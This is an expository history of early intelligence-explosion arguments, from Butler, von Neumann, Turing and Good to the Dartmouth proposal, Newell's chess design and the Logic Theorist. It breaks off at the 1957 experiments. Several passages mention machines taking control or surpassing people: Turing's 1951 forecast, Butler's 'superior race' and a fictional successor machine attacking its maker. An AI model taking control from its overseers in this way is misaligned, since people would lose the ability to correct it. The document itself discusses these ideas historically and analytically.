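# Early arguments for an intelligence explosion: how self-improving machines were first imagined, from Newell and Simon to EURISKO

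## What an intelligence-explosion argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-sustaining rise in machine intelligence that occurs because machines improve machines. The phrase comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. The idea has older roots in nineteenth-century speculation about machines that evolve. Many of the techniques for trying it out came from people who were not arguing for it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first programs to prove theorems and solve puzzles, developed a good number of these techniques in the 1950s and also made some bold forecasts.

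The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets Good's reasoning out in steps. There will be a machine as intelligent as a person, soon afterwards one more intelligent than any person, and soon after that one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step carries the proviso that nothing gets in the way. This version starts at human level, which no program of the 1950s, 60s or 70s came near. But Chalmers also points out that the process could in principle start much lower, with any system able to improve itself or to design something better. Four premises cover both starting points:

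1. Threshold: a machine can do some of the work that makes machines better.
2. Feedback: its improvements go into the system that makes the next ones.
3. Returns: each round of improvement makes the next at least as productive.
4. No outside limit: nothing such as hardware, slow experiments or human checking stops the process.

The early literature does not always make clear whether a writer is asserting a premise, arguing for it, or testing it on a running program.

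### The premises one by one

The threshold is the level of ability or complexity above which a machine can produce something better than itself. In its weak form, the premise requires only that a machine do a share of the work. This was conjecture seventy years ago, but it now holds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the approved code at the AI company Anthropic by May 2026. The share of research and development work there that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

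Feedback is common, but its effect is easy to overestimate. Better computer chips run better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues note, but people still did most of the designing. The feedback doesn't have to stay inside one program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads Good as describing a feedback process in technological development, which can pass through people, programs and equipment. The premise does require that the gains improve whatever is doing the improving. A chess program that gets better at chess does not get better at writing chess programs. Chalmers asks for a "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning that having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it.

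Chalmers calls the argument's assumption about returns the "proportionality thesis" and treats it as the most crucial one. The worry is that a 10 per cent rise in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent rise in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, which would total about 21 per cent even if it continued for ever. Chalmers replies that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. For example, Alan Turing could help to invent the computer, while an average person could not. This shows that ability matters, but not that the next step up will be as easy as the last, which is the point in dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the standard reason for doubt: researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to use up the easy gains first. Against that, Chan and colleagues cite estimates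 of between 1.2 and 1.9 for the "returns to research effort" in AI, where a value above 1 means that growth in automated research labour outpaces the rising difficulty of research. The estimates assume full automation and rest on limited data.

Outside limits could also slow or stop an intelligence explosion. Chalmers observes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, but he thinks a lack of will or deliberate prevention is the more likely obstacle. Economists worry more about equipment. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), treat AI research as needing both thinking and computing power for experiments, and ask how far more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If extra thinking cannot replace computing power, even a million clever machines would be held back by the computers they share. Genewein,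 Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, expect some kind of friction to flatten growth into an S-curve well before it reaches infinity, but they do not know where the curve will bend. The argument only requires that returns hold up, and that outside limits do not take effect, for enough rounds of self-improvement to get far beyond human ability.

### Learning, learning to learn, and designing a successor

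People use "self-improving" for at least three different things, and much of the confusion in the early literature comes from sliding between them.

A program can get better at a task by a fixed learning method. Tom Mitchell's textbook definition of machine learning, which *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adopts, requires only that performance at some class of tasks improve with experience. The designer normally decides in advance how the program will learn. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 is the best-known early case. Its play changed in response to results, but its learning algorithm stayed as Samuel wrote it, so Ren, Chen and colleagues do not count it as fully self-improving in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). It does qualify under a broader definition, which counts any change a program makes to itself that improves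 its later performance. But a fixed method gives no reason to expect the tenth round of learning to go better than the ninth.

A program can also improve its learning method. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses the example of a robot learning to grasp. The robot may grasp better with practice while its training procedure stays the same. Alternatively, the system may rewrite the code that scores its attempts and use the new version to train its next controller, so that later learning depends on its own revision. Watching the robot's hand does not show which of these has happened. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, which gives the old and new procedures the same starting learner and the same resources and compares which produces the better learner.

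Good had in mind a machine that designs a successor, which it can do without changing itself. For the chain to continue, the successor must be a better designer as well as better at its other tasks, and a machine can improve at those tasks without improving at design. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that, among present-day systems, the best agent is not necessarily the one most capable of producing stronger descendants.

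Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. It can happen through a revised learning method or a line of successors, but neither guarantees it. For example, a program might use a fixed rule to revise its learning method without improving the rule itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a demanding standard in which each system in the sequence must help produce one that can make comparable further improvements with less work.

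### The gain ratio

A simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on the returns premise. The gain ratio is the gain from one round of self-improvement divided by the gain from the previous round. In this example, the first round adds 10 points to some score, and the ratio then stays constant.

| Gain ratio | Total gain after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
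|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5 | just under 20 | just under 20 | never exceeds 20 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 65 | 88 | never exceeds 100 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | 200 | grows by 10 a round |
| 1.1 | 33 | 159 | 573 | grows ever faster |

With a ratio of 0.5, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and shrink toward zero, even though every round is a real improvement and feeds the next. With a ratio of 1.1, the gains keep growing, and the twentieth round adds about 61 points. But early rounds may not show which kind of process is under way. Gains eventually die out at a ratio of 0.9 and grow without limit at 1.1, yet after three rounds the total gains are 27 and 33, a difference that a rough test of machine ability could easily miss. A program that improves itself two or three times is therefore weak evidence either way.

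The gain ratio also depends on the scale. Scores of 10, 20, 40 and 80 have a gain ratio of 2, but their logarithms rise in equal steps, which makes the ratio 1. This problem arises in practice. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so progress that looks steady in rating points is exponential in the odds of beating a given opponent.

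The gain ratio also doesn't measure how long each round takes, so a ratio above 1 isn't enough for an explosion. At a ratio of 1.1, with every round taking a year, gaining the 573 points takes twenty years. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because improvements get harder to find and test, the same twenty rounds take more than a million years.

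Rounds that get shorter have the opposite effect. Ord retells a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, machines take over the research that doubles computing speed, so each doubling also doubles the researchers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the endless series fits within four years. On this timetable, even a ratio of 1 produces unlimited gains by a fixed date. With a ratio of 0.5, the gains still stop short of 20 points, but they approach that limit sooner.

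Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of improvement could shorten towards zero, because each one must take some minimum time. Any such minimum rules out infinite growth by a fixed date, though growth could still be alarmingly fast. It could also speed up for reasons unrelated to returns. Sunehag notes that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each comparable advance takes more work, if enough workers or machines are added.

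### Stored programs and heuristic search

The first attempts to build any of this ran on computers of the 1950s, which filled a room, used vacuum tubes and typically held a few thousand numbers in working memory. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes the general type. The memory consists of numbered boxes, each of which can hold a number of, for example, ten digits. An arithmetic unit adds and multiplies, and a program, a sequence of elementary orders, controls the whole machine. The order "A 372, 451, 133" makes the machine add the contents of boxes 372 and 451 and put the sum in box 133. The order "C 291, 118, 345" makes it compare the numbers in boxes 291 and 118. If the number in box 291 is larger, the machine goes on to the next order; if not, it takes its next order from box 345.

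So the boxes hold orders as well as numbers. If 1 stands for "add", the first of those orders becomes the ten-digit number 1372451133. The machine can add 1 to it, as it can to any number, and the result, 1372451134, is an order to put the sum in box 134 instead of box 133. A stored-program computer like this one keeps its instructions in memory in the same form as its data, so a program can alter another program, or itself, while it runs. Programmers of the period did this routinely, for ordinary tasks such as working down a list of boxes.

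Getting a program to modify itself was never as hard as getting it to improve itself. Most arbitrary changes to a working program break it, so the program needs some way to find the few changes that help among a vast number of possible ones.

Chess gives a sense of how vast such numbers get. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. Shannon took a game to last 40 such pairs of moves, which makes 1,000 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 10 to the power 120 paths. A machine that checked a million of them every second would need more than 10 to the power 90 years to choose its first move. (Shannon was being generous. The division comes out nearer 10 to the power 106.)

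Human players manage because they consider almost none of the possible continuations. Shannon cites an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, examined 16 lines of play and 44 positions. Shannon wanted the machine to be selective too. It should follow up checks, captures and threats, give quiet moves less attention, and stop only where no exchange of pieces is under way. There it would score the position by a rough formula: nine points for a queen, five for a rook and one for a pawn, with a deduction for weak pawns. A rule of thumb like this, which cuts down a search without guaranteeing a solution, is called a heuristic. Heuristic search explores only the possibilities that heuristics pick out. It can miss the best move, because giving up a piece scores badly under a crude rule but sometimes wins the game.

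Shannon saw that the chief weakness of such a machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes. A higher-level program could adjust the numbers in the scoring formula according to the results of games, though none of the methods Shannon had thought of seemed very practical. That program would itself have stayed as written, so it would have been a fixed learning method in the sense above. But if heuristics can guide a search for good moves, other heuristics can guide a search for good heuristics, and a computer that holds both kinds in its memory can, in principle, rewrite either.

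## Self-improving machines from Samuel Butler to Alan Turing, 1863–1951

People imagined machines that surpass their makers long before anyone had a computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who had been reading *On the Origin of Species*. Butler thought that machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, had developed much faster than animals or plants, and he suggested that machines were evolving too. Watches, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, people took the place of natural selection by keeping and developing the machines that served them best.

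Butler expected that over the ages machines would gain a power of self-regulation that would do for them what intellect had done for people, and would become the superior race. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. It's hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Commentators disagree even about whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it, according to Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, *Babbage Meets Darwin* (2020).

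Butler never settled who would build the next generation of machines. In the letter he wrote that people would always do this, but a few sentences later he wrote that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own, because people had an interest in it. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Taylor and Dorin also discuss, a character argues that machines already reproduce as a group, since other machines helped to make nearly all of them. The character also sees "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements".

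In this feedback process, better machines encourage people to put more work into machines, which leads to better machines. But the process doesn't make people more skilful at improving machines, so it gives no reason to expect each round of improvement to be larger or quicker than the last. Butler came closer to giving such a reason in an 1865 essay, which treated machines as extra limbs that add to people's physical and mental powers. If those powers include skill at making machines, better machines also make people better at building them. By the time of *Erewhon*, though, Butler feared that machines would make people degenerate.

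He wasn't the first to write about self-reproducing machines. Taylor and Dorin's *Afterword* (2024) points to works by John Adolphus Etzler from the 1820s to the 1840s. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, the future economist, described to a Cambridge discussion club a machine that could learn. Its brain was a set of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a loose band, which tightened with each repetition until turning one wheel would turn the other. Marshall supposed that such a machine might also make others like itself, with small accidental differences, and that natural selection would favour those best at keeping themselves supplied with fuel. Although the machine could learn, improvements from one generation to the next still came by chance. Marshall's paper wasn't published until 1994.

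### Machines that design machines

Writers of magazine fiction imagined machines designed by other machines, rather than by people or chance. In S. Fowler Wright's story "Automata" (1929), which Taylor and Dorin describe in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, machines design their own offspring and eventually replace the human race. The American writer John W. Campbell described such a sequence in more detail in *The Last Evolution* (1932).

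In Campbell's story, invaders from another star attack an Earth where thinking machines do all the necessary work. To find a defence, the machines pool their knowledge in a new brain-machine, F-1, which they finish in a day. F-1 burns out its own generators building a smaller machine, F-2. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing, because "my type is better". F-2 then builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to create a being of pure force, which sends the invaders home.

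Each machine in this chain is more capable than its maker and soon builds the next, so the story has both a threshold and feedback. But the machines depend on people for their best ideas. Roal, a human scientist, suggests the line of thought that leads to F-2's energy source, and later hints at the being of force. The chain also stops with the beings of force, which fill the solar system about 125,000 years later and have not been replaced. Campbell did see that a successor might turn on its maker. The first being of force attacks F-2, which has to destroy it and try again.

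Campbell published "The Machine" (1935) under the name Don A. Stuart. In Taylor and Dorin's summary, the people of another planet build a thinking machine and set it to make better versions of itself. The final machine looks after all their needs so well that they lose their intelligence and start to treat it as a god. It then leaves so that they can learn to live without it. This is close to the modern idea of recursive self-improvement, but Campbell simply assumes that each version will be able to make a better one.

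### Did Condorcet get there first?

None of these writers used mathematics. In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (AI Magazine, 2019), Prasad argues that the French mathematician Condorcet had modelled an intelligence explosion in the eighteenth century. The claim rests on Condorcet's 1785 essay on probability and voting and his sketch of the progress of the human mind, which he wrote while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution.

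The essay contains what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on whether a statement is true, and each member decides independently and has the same chance of being right, above 50 per cent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

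Prasad calls this approach to certainty "Condorcet's singularity" and describes a virtuous circle. Better collective judgement leads to better teaching, which makes each voter more reliable, and to better medicine, which increases the number of voters. Both changes improve the next round of judgements.

The theorem describes a single vote on a single question, so it doesn't contain this circle. It doesn't connect one vote to the next or specify how quickly teaching responds. The majority's chance of being right also can't exceed 100 per cent, so adding voters soon makes almost no difference. The theorem's conditions are also easily broken. If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, and if everyone learns from the same teachers, their mistakes are no longer independent.

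The feedback comes from the later sketch, where Condorcet wrote that progress in the sciences advances education, which in turn advances the sciences. He recognized that scarce resources might stop the population growing, but he thought that growing knowledge could keep progress going. Condorcet described this sketch as an outline for a larger work that would supply the proofs, and died in prison in 1794 without writing it. He gave an early statement of the feedback premise, applied to people and schools, but did not model an explosion. Prasad's case depends on a broad definition of the hypothesis, which counts any accelerating growth of knowledge and technology that radically changes humanity, even if machines play no part.

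### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The American writer Wilford Hall had already raised a common-sense objection that applies to Campbell's stories in 1891, while arguing that life needed a divine creator. Hall seems to have accepted that a machine might reproduce itself, but thought that no inventor would expect a machine to produce inventions more complex than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design some of the first stored-program computers, took this intuition seriously and tried to find where it fails. He gave his answer in lectures in 1948 and 1949. The 1949 lectures appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed.

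Von Neumann began with two ideas that both seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things reproduce, and over many generations they have produced descendants far more complex than their ancestors. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of the second machine and rules for building it, so it seems that the first must be more complicated. In that case complexity is "degenerative", and each generation of machines will be simpler than the last.

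To test this, von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a large container among an unlimited supply of simple parts. He needed only about a dozen kinds, including girders, switches that pass on or block a signal, "muscles" that contract, and devices that join parts together or cut them apart. The choice of parts matters because if each were as capable as a living organism, there would be nothing left to explain, and if each were a single atom, the problem would become one of physics and chemistry. He left fuel and energy out of the model.

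Any machine made from these parts can be described in a code of ones and zeros. In the container, the description takes the form of a chain of girders, with a side piece attached for each one and no side piece for each zero. This chain is the instruction tape. The self-reproducing machine has three units to work on it:

1. The constructor, A, reads the description of any machine, collects the parts and builds that machine, using up the description as it goes.
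2. The copier, B, takes any description and makes two copies of it.
3. The control unit, C, starts the copier, then the constructor. It then attaches the spare description to the newly built machine and cuts them both loose.

Neither the constructor (A) nor the copier (B) can reproduce itself. The constructor can build a machine only if someone supplies a description, which is as complex as the machine, and two copies of a description are no more complex than one. But A, B and the control unit (C) together are also a machine, so they have a description too. When that description is on the tape, the copier duplicates it, the constructor uses one copy to build a new A, B and C, and the control unit attaches the other copy to them. The result is a complete machine with its own tape. Burks points out in a note that the parent has no tape left unless the copier makes a third copy.

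Von Neumann's design avoids an apparent endless regress, in which a machine's full description of itself would need to include a description of that description, and so on. Taylor and Dorin explain in *From Idea to Reality* that he did this by using the tape in two ways. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape needs to describe only A, B and C. Von Neumann also denied that the argument was circular, because he had defined A, B and C to work with any description before he chose the one that describes them.

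Von Neumann later moved the design to a grid of square cells, each of which can be in one of 29 states, so that he could prove every step. He stopped work on it in about 1953, and Burks completed the design. According to Taylor and Dorin, one such machine and its tape take up roughly 200,000 cells, and the first working version, which was somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995.

### The critical size

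So a machine can make another as complex as itself. To show that it can make something more complex, von Neumann added a further unit, D, which could be any machine. If A, B and C have a tape that describes A, B, C and D, they will build a machine with all four units and give it a copy of the tape, so the offspring has everything the parent had, plus D.

This refutes Hall, at least if complexity means the number of parts. But somebody had to put the design for D on the tape at the beginning. The offspring then makes exact copies of itself, so complexity rises only once unless something keeps writing better tapes.

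In von Neumann's scheme, tapes changed only by accident. A random change to the part describing A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, while a change to the part describing D produces a slightly different D, which later generations inherit. This resembles biological mutation, as he intended, and natural selection could in principle build on it. But he did not argue that the changes would accumulate in a useful direction, or say how fast they would do so.

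He nevertheless drew a much larger conclusion from the construction, claiming in 1949 that machines below a critical size can make only simpler machines. Above that size, the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself. He guessed that the critical size would be in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but admitted that he had no good estimate. He also said that the claim would remain vague until someone defined complexity properly. By complexity he mainly meant the ability to do difficult things, for which the number of parts was only a crude substitute.

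In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann was more careful. He asked whether one machine can build another, whether a single machine can build every other kind, whether a machine can reproduce itself, and whether machines building machines can progress from simple types to increasingly complicated ones. He promised to answer yes to the first three, but wrote that the fourth first needed a clearer formulation, especially of what it would mean for one machine to be more "efficient" than another. He showed how machines could reproduce without losing complexity, but only suggested that they could keep improving indefinitely.

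Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, judges that the 1949 passage came very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion. It does contain a threshold and feedback, since the offspring inherits the machinery that makes the next generation. But the machinery that builds is not intelligent. It can make anything that someone describes to it, without being able to think of anything worth making. There is also no argument about returns, and the unlimited supply of parts removes the outside limits by assumption. (The "singularity" that von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam remembered him talking about had to do with the pace of technology, not with this construction.)

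Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist whose simplified model of nerve cells von Neumann had used for his switches, retold the argument in 1952. He agreed that simple machines make only simpler ones, and that this limit disappears once a machine is complex enough. He also described the self-reproducing machine as inherently capable of learning, so that "it could make other machines better adapted to its environment". This addition is promising because a machine that learns can aim at improvements, which von Neumann had left to accident. But von Neumann's copier duplicates the tape as it stands, so unless the machine can write what it has learned onto the tape, its offspring will have to start learning from the beginning.

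### Turing's atomic pile and child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing approached the question through machine intelligence. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) is best known for the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. Turing also replied to Ada Lovelace's 1843 objection that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

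Turing suggested that, on Lovelace's view, a person can put an idea into a machine, and the machine will respond and then fall quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a small pile sets off a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought that most human minds are "subcritical", meaning that an idea produces on average less than one further idea. A few are "supercritical" and can turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too.

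The arithmetic is the same as for the gain ratio, and the threshold is one new idea per idea. But Turing was counting ideas within a single mind. A supercritical mind can have more and more ideas without getting better at having them or designing a better mind. Turing himself described the comparison as a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than a convincing argument.

Turing guessed that a machine could play the imitation game well with about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years to fill that much storage, even if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program to simulate a child's mind, and then educating it. The teacher might use rewards and punishments to make the machine more or less likely to repeat what it had just done.

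The first child machine would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter would have to try several and see which learned best. Turing compared this to evolution, with changes to the machine as the mutations and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be quicker than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will cure it. Butler had also described people choosing which machines to develop, but Turing's experimenters would know what they were looking for.

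Turing also expected machines to take over part of the work. A machine might help to write its own programs, or predict the effect of altering its own structure. It could observe the results of its behaviour and change its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He recognised that it sounds paradoxical for a machine to change its own rules if those rules determine everything it does. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the basic ones stay fixed. The child machine is therefore a program with a fixed learning method. A better machine would come from the experimenter's next attempt, or from a machine that had learned enough to help with the design, but Turing did not connect the two into a cycle.

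Turing made his boldest forecast a year later in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He referred to Butler's *Erewhon* in support. His reasons were that machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Both could make machines steadily more knowledgeable than people without any machine designing a better one, so his argument differs from the one for an intelligence explosion, although the forecast is similar.

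### Good's threshold

The same year, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war, reviewed a book on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree, which Turing had quoted when answering Lovelace. Good (1951) wrote that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

This threshold is easier to recognise than von Neumann's, which was one of size rather than ability. It also concerns programming, which Turing had identified as the main obstacle, since a machine that could program itself would not need sixty people to work for fifty years. But programming can mean either turning someone else's plan into code or working out what the program should do. A machine could become very good at the first without being able to do the second, and only the second would let it design a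 better mind. Good did not set out what such a machine would do next until 1959.

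## The Logic Theorist and the Dartmouth proposal, 1955–1957

Four years after Good's review, self-improvement appeared on a research agenda. In August 1955 four American researchers proposed that ten people spend two months the next summer at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, studying what they called "artificial intelligence". They were John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky, who had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve cells; Nathaniel Rochester, a computer designer at IBM; and Claude Shannon, who had written the 1950 paper on chess. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) began with the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to learn how to make machines use language, form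 concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, "and improve themselves".

Self-improvement is the fifth of seven topics in the proposal and gets three sentences. McCarthy and colleagues thought that a truly intelligent machine would probably do things that "may best be described as self-improvement". They added that some existing schemes for this deserved further study, and that researchers could probably study the question abstractly. They didn't name the schemes, or say what the machine would improve or how to measure the result. They treated self-improvement as something an intelligent machine would do, and didn't suggest that it could make a machine far more intelligent or that one improvement might make the next one easier.

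The proposal comes closer to the later argument in its first topic, on computers themselves. There the four wrote that the major obstacle to simulating the higher functions of the brain was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have", rather than the machines' speed or memory. If so, a machine that could write better programs than people would remove the major obstacle. This is close to the threshold Good had described in 1951, but McCarthy and his colleagues did not make the connection.

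In the full proposal, each of the four also described what he would work on himself, and none chose self-improvement. Shannon planned to study reliable computing with unreliable parts, and models of the brain in very simple environments. Minsky hoped to design a machine that would build a model of its surroundings and try out actions in that model before taking them. McCarthy was interested in language, and noted that a user of English can refer to himself in it, which no existing formal language allowed. Rochester wanted a machine to show originality, which he thought would probably require some randomness. But he warned that if a computer generated a random number once in every 10,000 steps and executed it as an instruction, the result would probably be chaos.

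### Newell's plan for a chess machine

Allen Newell had already published a much more detailed scheme. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, and hoped to program its computer, the JOHNNIAC, to learn to play good chess. *The Chess Machine* (Newell, 1955) described only a design for the program.

The machine would consist of a vast collection of rules of thumb, each a small program that oversimplified some aspect of the game. Some rules would deal with chess, while others would determine what the machine did next or how it interpreted other rules. Newell doubted that a person could work out in advance which set of rules would work well together, because the rules would affect each other in too many hidden ways. He concluded that the machine would have to learn the rules.

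Suppose the machine is playing White and its goal is to capture a black bishop with a rook. If the black queen can recapture, the machine might adopt the subgoal of blocking the queen. It then looks for moves that achieve the subgoal and, if it finds none, uses "transformation rules" to find more subgoals. One such rule might be to try defending the attackers whenever the goal is to attack a piece. The machine would more often choose rules that had worked well in the past.

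To learn, the machine would generate a few additions or changes to its rules and keep those that improved its performance. Newell saw that the result of a game gives too little information for this, because it depends on so many decisions. He proposed that the machine instead give credit each time it achieved a goal, by strengthening the transformation rules that had suggested the subgoals, even if it went on to lose the game.

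The design came close to recursive self-improvement in one respect. Newell wanted to write all the rules in a language that could refer to the machine's own parts as well as to the chessboard, so that the machine could test its rules and find which ones were causing trouble. It would search for new rules much as it searched for subgoals, using transformation rules to suggest useful kinds of change. The transformation rules would be in the same language, so the machine could in principle have revised the rules it used for revising rules, though Newell did not propose this.

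He thought that the more mechanisms the machine had, the more information it would get that it could learn from. A machine that had added more rules would therefore learn more from each game, but it would also have more rules to test and adjust. If the information grows in proportion to the number of rules, the amount available for each rule stays the same, and there is no reason to expect learning to speed up.

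Newell admitted that nobody could predict whether such complicated mechanisms would work. He intended to find out whether a collection of rules of thumb could "pull itself up by its bootstraps" and learn to play good chess. This learning was limited to chess, and he did not suggest that the machine would go on to design better machines.

### How the Logic Theorist finds a proof

In the autumn of 1955, Newell began using computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). He worked with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND, and Herbert Simon, a professor at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. Their first program, which became known as the Logic Theorist, or LT, proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon specified it in *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), which does not yet deal with running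 it on a computer.

LT worked on the most elementary part of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The letters in this part stand for whole statements, such as "frogs are fish", and the theorems are combinations of letters that are true whatever statements the letters stand for. "A implies B" is short for "not-A or B". A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom, a previously proved theorem, or a consequence of earlier statements.

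The rules of logic determine which steps are legal, but not which are useful, just as the rules of chess don't pick out good moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe the methods that LT uses to choose its steps. All of them start from the statement to be proved and work backward:

- **Substitution.** LT looks for a known theorem that turns into the target when other expressions replace its letters, or when definitions replace words such as "implies".
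- **Detachment.** To prove B, LT looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B". It then only has to prove A.
- **Chaining.** To prove "a implies c", LT looks for a known theorem "a implies b" and tries to prove "b implies c". It can also do this from the other end, by starting with "b implies c" and trying to prove "a implies b".

The Logic Theorist tries substitution first, then detachment, then the two kinds of chaining. Substitution either proves the target or fails. The other methods replace the target with a new problem, which the program adds to a list and can try to solve with the same methods.

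Before trying a known theorem, LT checks whether it resembles the target. It counts the levels, distinct letters and places where letters occur in each expression, and considers only theorems whose counts match the target's. For substitution, only about one theorem in ten passes this test. Computing the counts for the axioms takes about twenty seconds at the start but saves about a third of the computing time later. The test is a heuristic, so it may reject a theorem that would have worked.

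In a simple example, LT has to prove the first theorem in chapter 2 of *Principia*, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p". One of the axioms is "(A or A) implies A". Each has one distinct letter, which occurs twice on the left and once on the right, so LT tries to make the two match.

The main difference is on the left, where the axiom has "or" and the target has "implies". By definition, "not-A or B" means the same as "A implies B", so LT can turn the "or" into "implies" if the expression before it begins with "not". It therefore puts not-A in place of A. Once it has made the replacement, only the letters differ, and LT puts p in place of A. The finished proof runs:

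1. (A or A) implies A. This is the axiom.
2. (not-A or not-A) implies not-A. LT has put not-A for A throughout.
3. (A implies not-A) implies not-A. LT has applied the definition of "implies" to the left side.
4. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. LT has put p for A, which gives the target.

LT did not have to guess what to put for A, because the differences between the axiom and the target determined each change.

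LT sometimes has to try more than one method. To prove "p implies p", it first tries substitution, finds no suitable theorem, and moves on to detachment. Substituting not-p for q in the theorem "p implies (q or p)" gives "p implies (not-p or p)", which means "p implies (p implies p)". To detach "p implies p" from this, LT would have to prove p by itself, but p could be any statement, true or false. LT then proves the theorem by chaining. It already has "p implies (p or p)", so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which it gets from the axiom used above.

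### The alternative of trying everything

A program could also look for a proof by generating every theorem that follows from the axioms until it happened to reach the right one. In the axiom "(A or A) implies A", for example, it could replace A with p, not-p, "p or q", "not-p or q", and so on without end. Every result would be a valid theorem, but almost none would be the one it was trying to prove.

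Newell and colleagues describe a crude way to reduce this search, which is to substitute only letters that occur in the target. LT goes further by comparing the target with the expression it is substituting into. To get "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)", it compares the first letter of each and finds that p must become r, whatever comes later. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main algorithm for exhaustive search would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that LT proved in a few minutes.

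The estimate shows how much the heuristics helped compared with exhaustive generation of proofs, which was a weak baseline, but not that a machine needs heuristics for this kind of logic. A much quicker way to check whether a simple statement is always true is to try each combination of true and false for its letters. "(p implies not-p) implies not-p" has only one letter, so there are two cases, and it is true in both. With two letters there are four cases. This method doesn't produce a proof from the axioms of *Principia*, which was LT's task.

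### The experiments of 1957

Newell, Shaw and Simon first reported their experiments in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* in February 1957. They ran the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second. Its fast memory held 4,096 words of 40 bits each, and slower magnetic drums held another 9,216 words.

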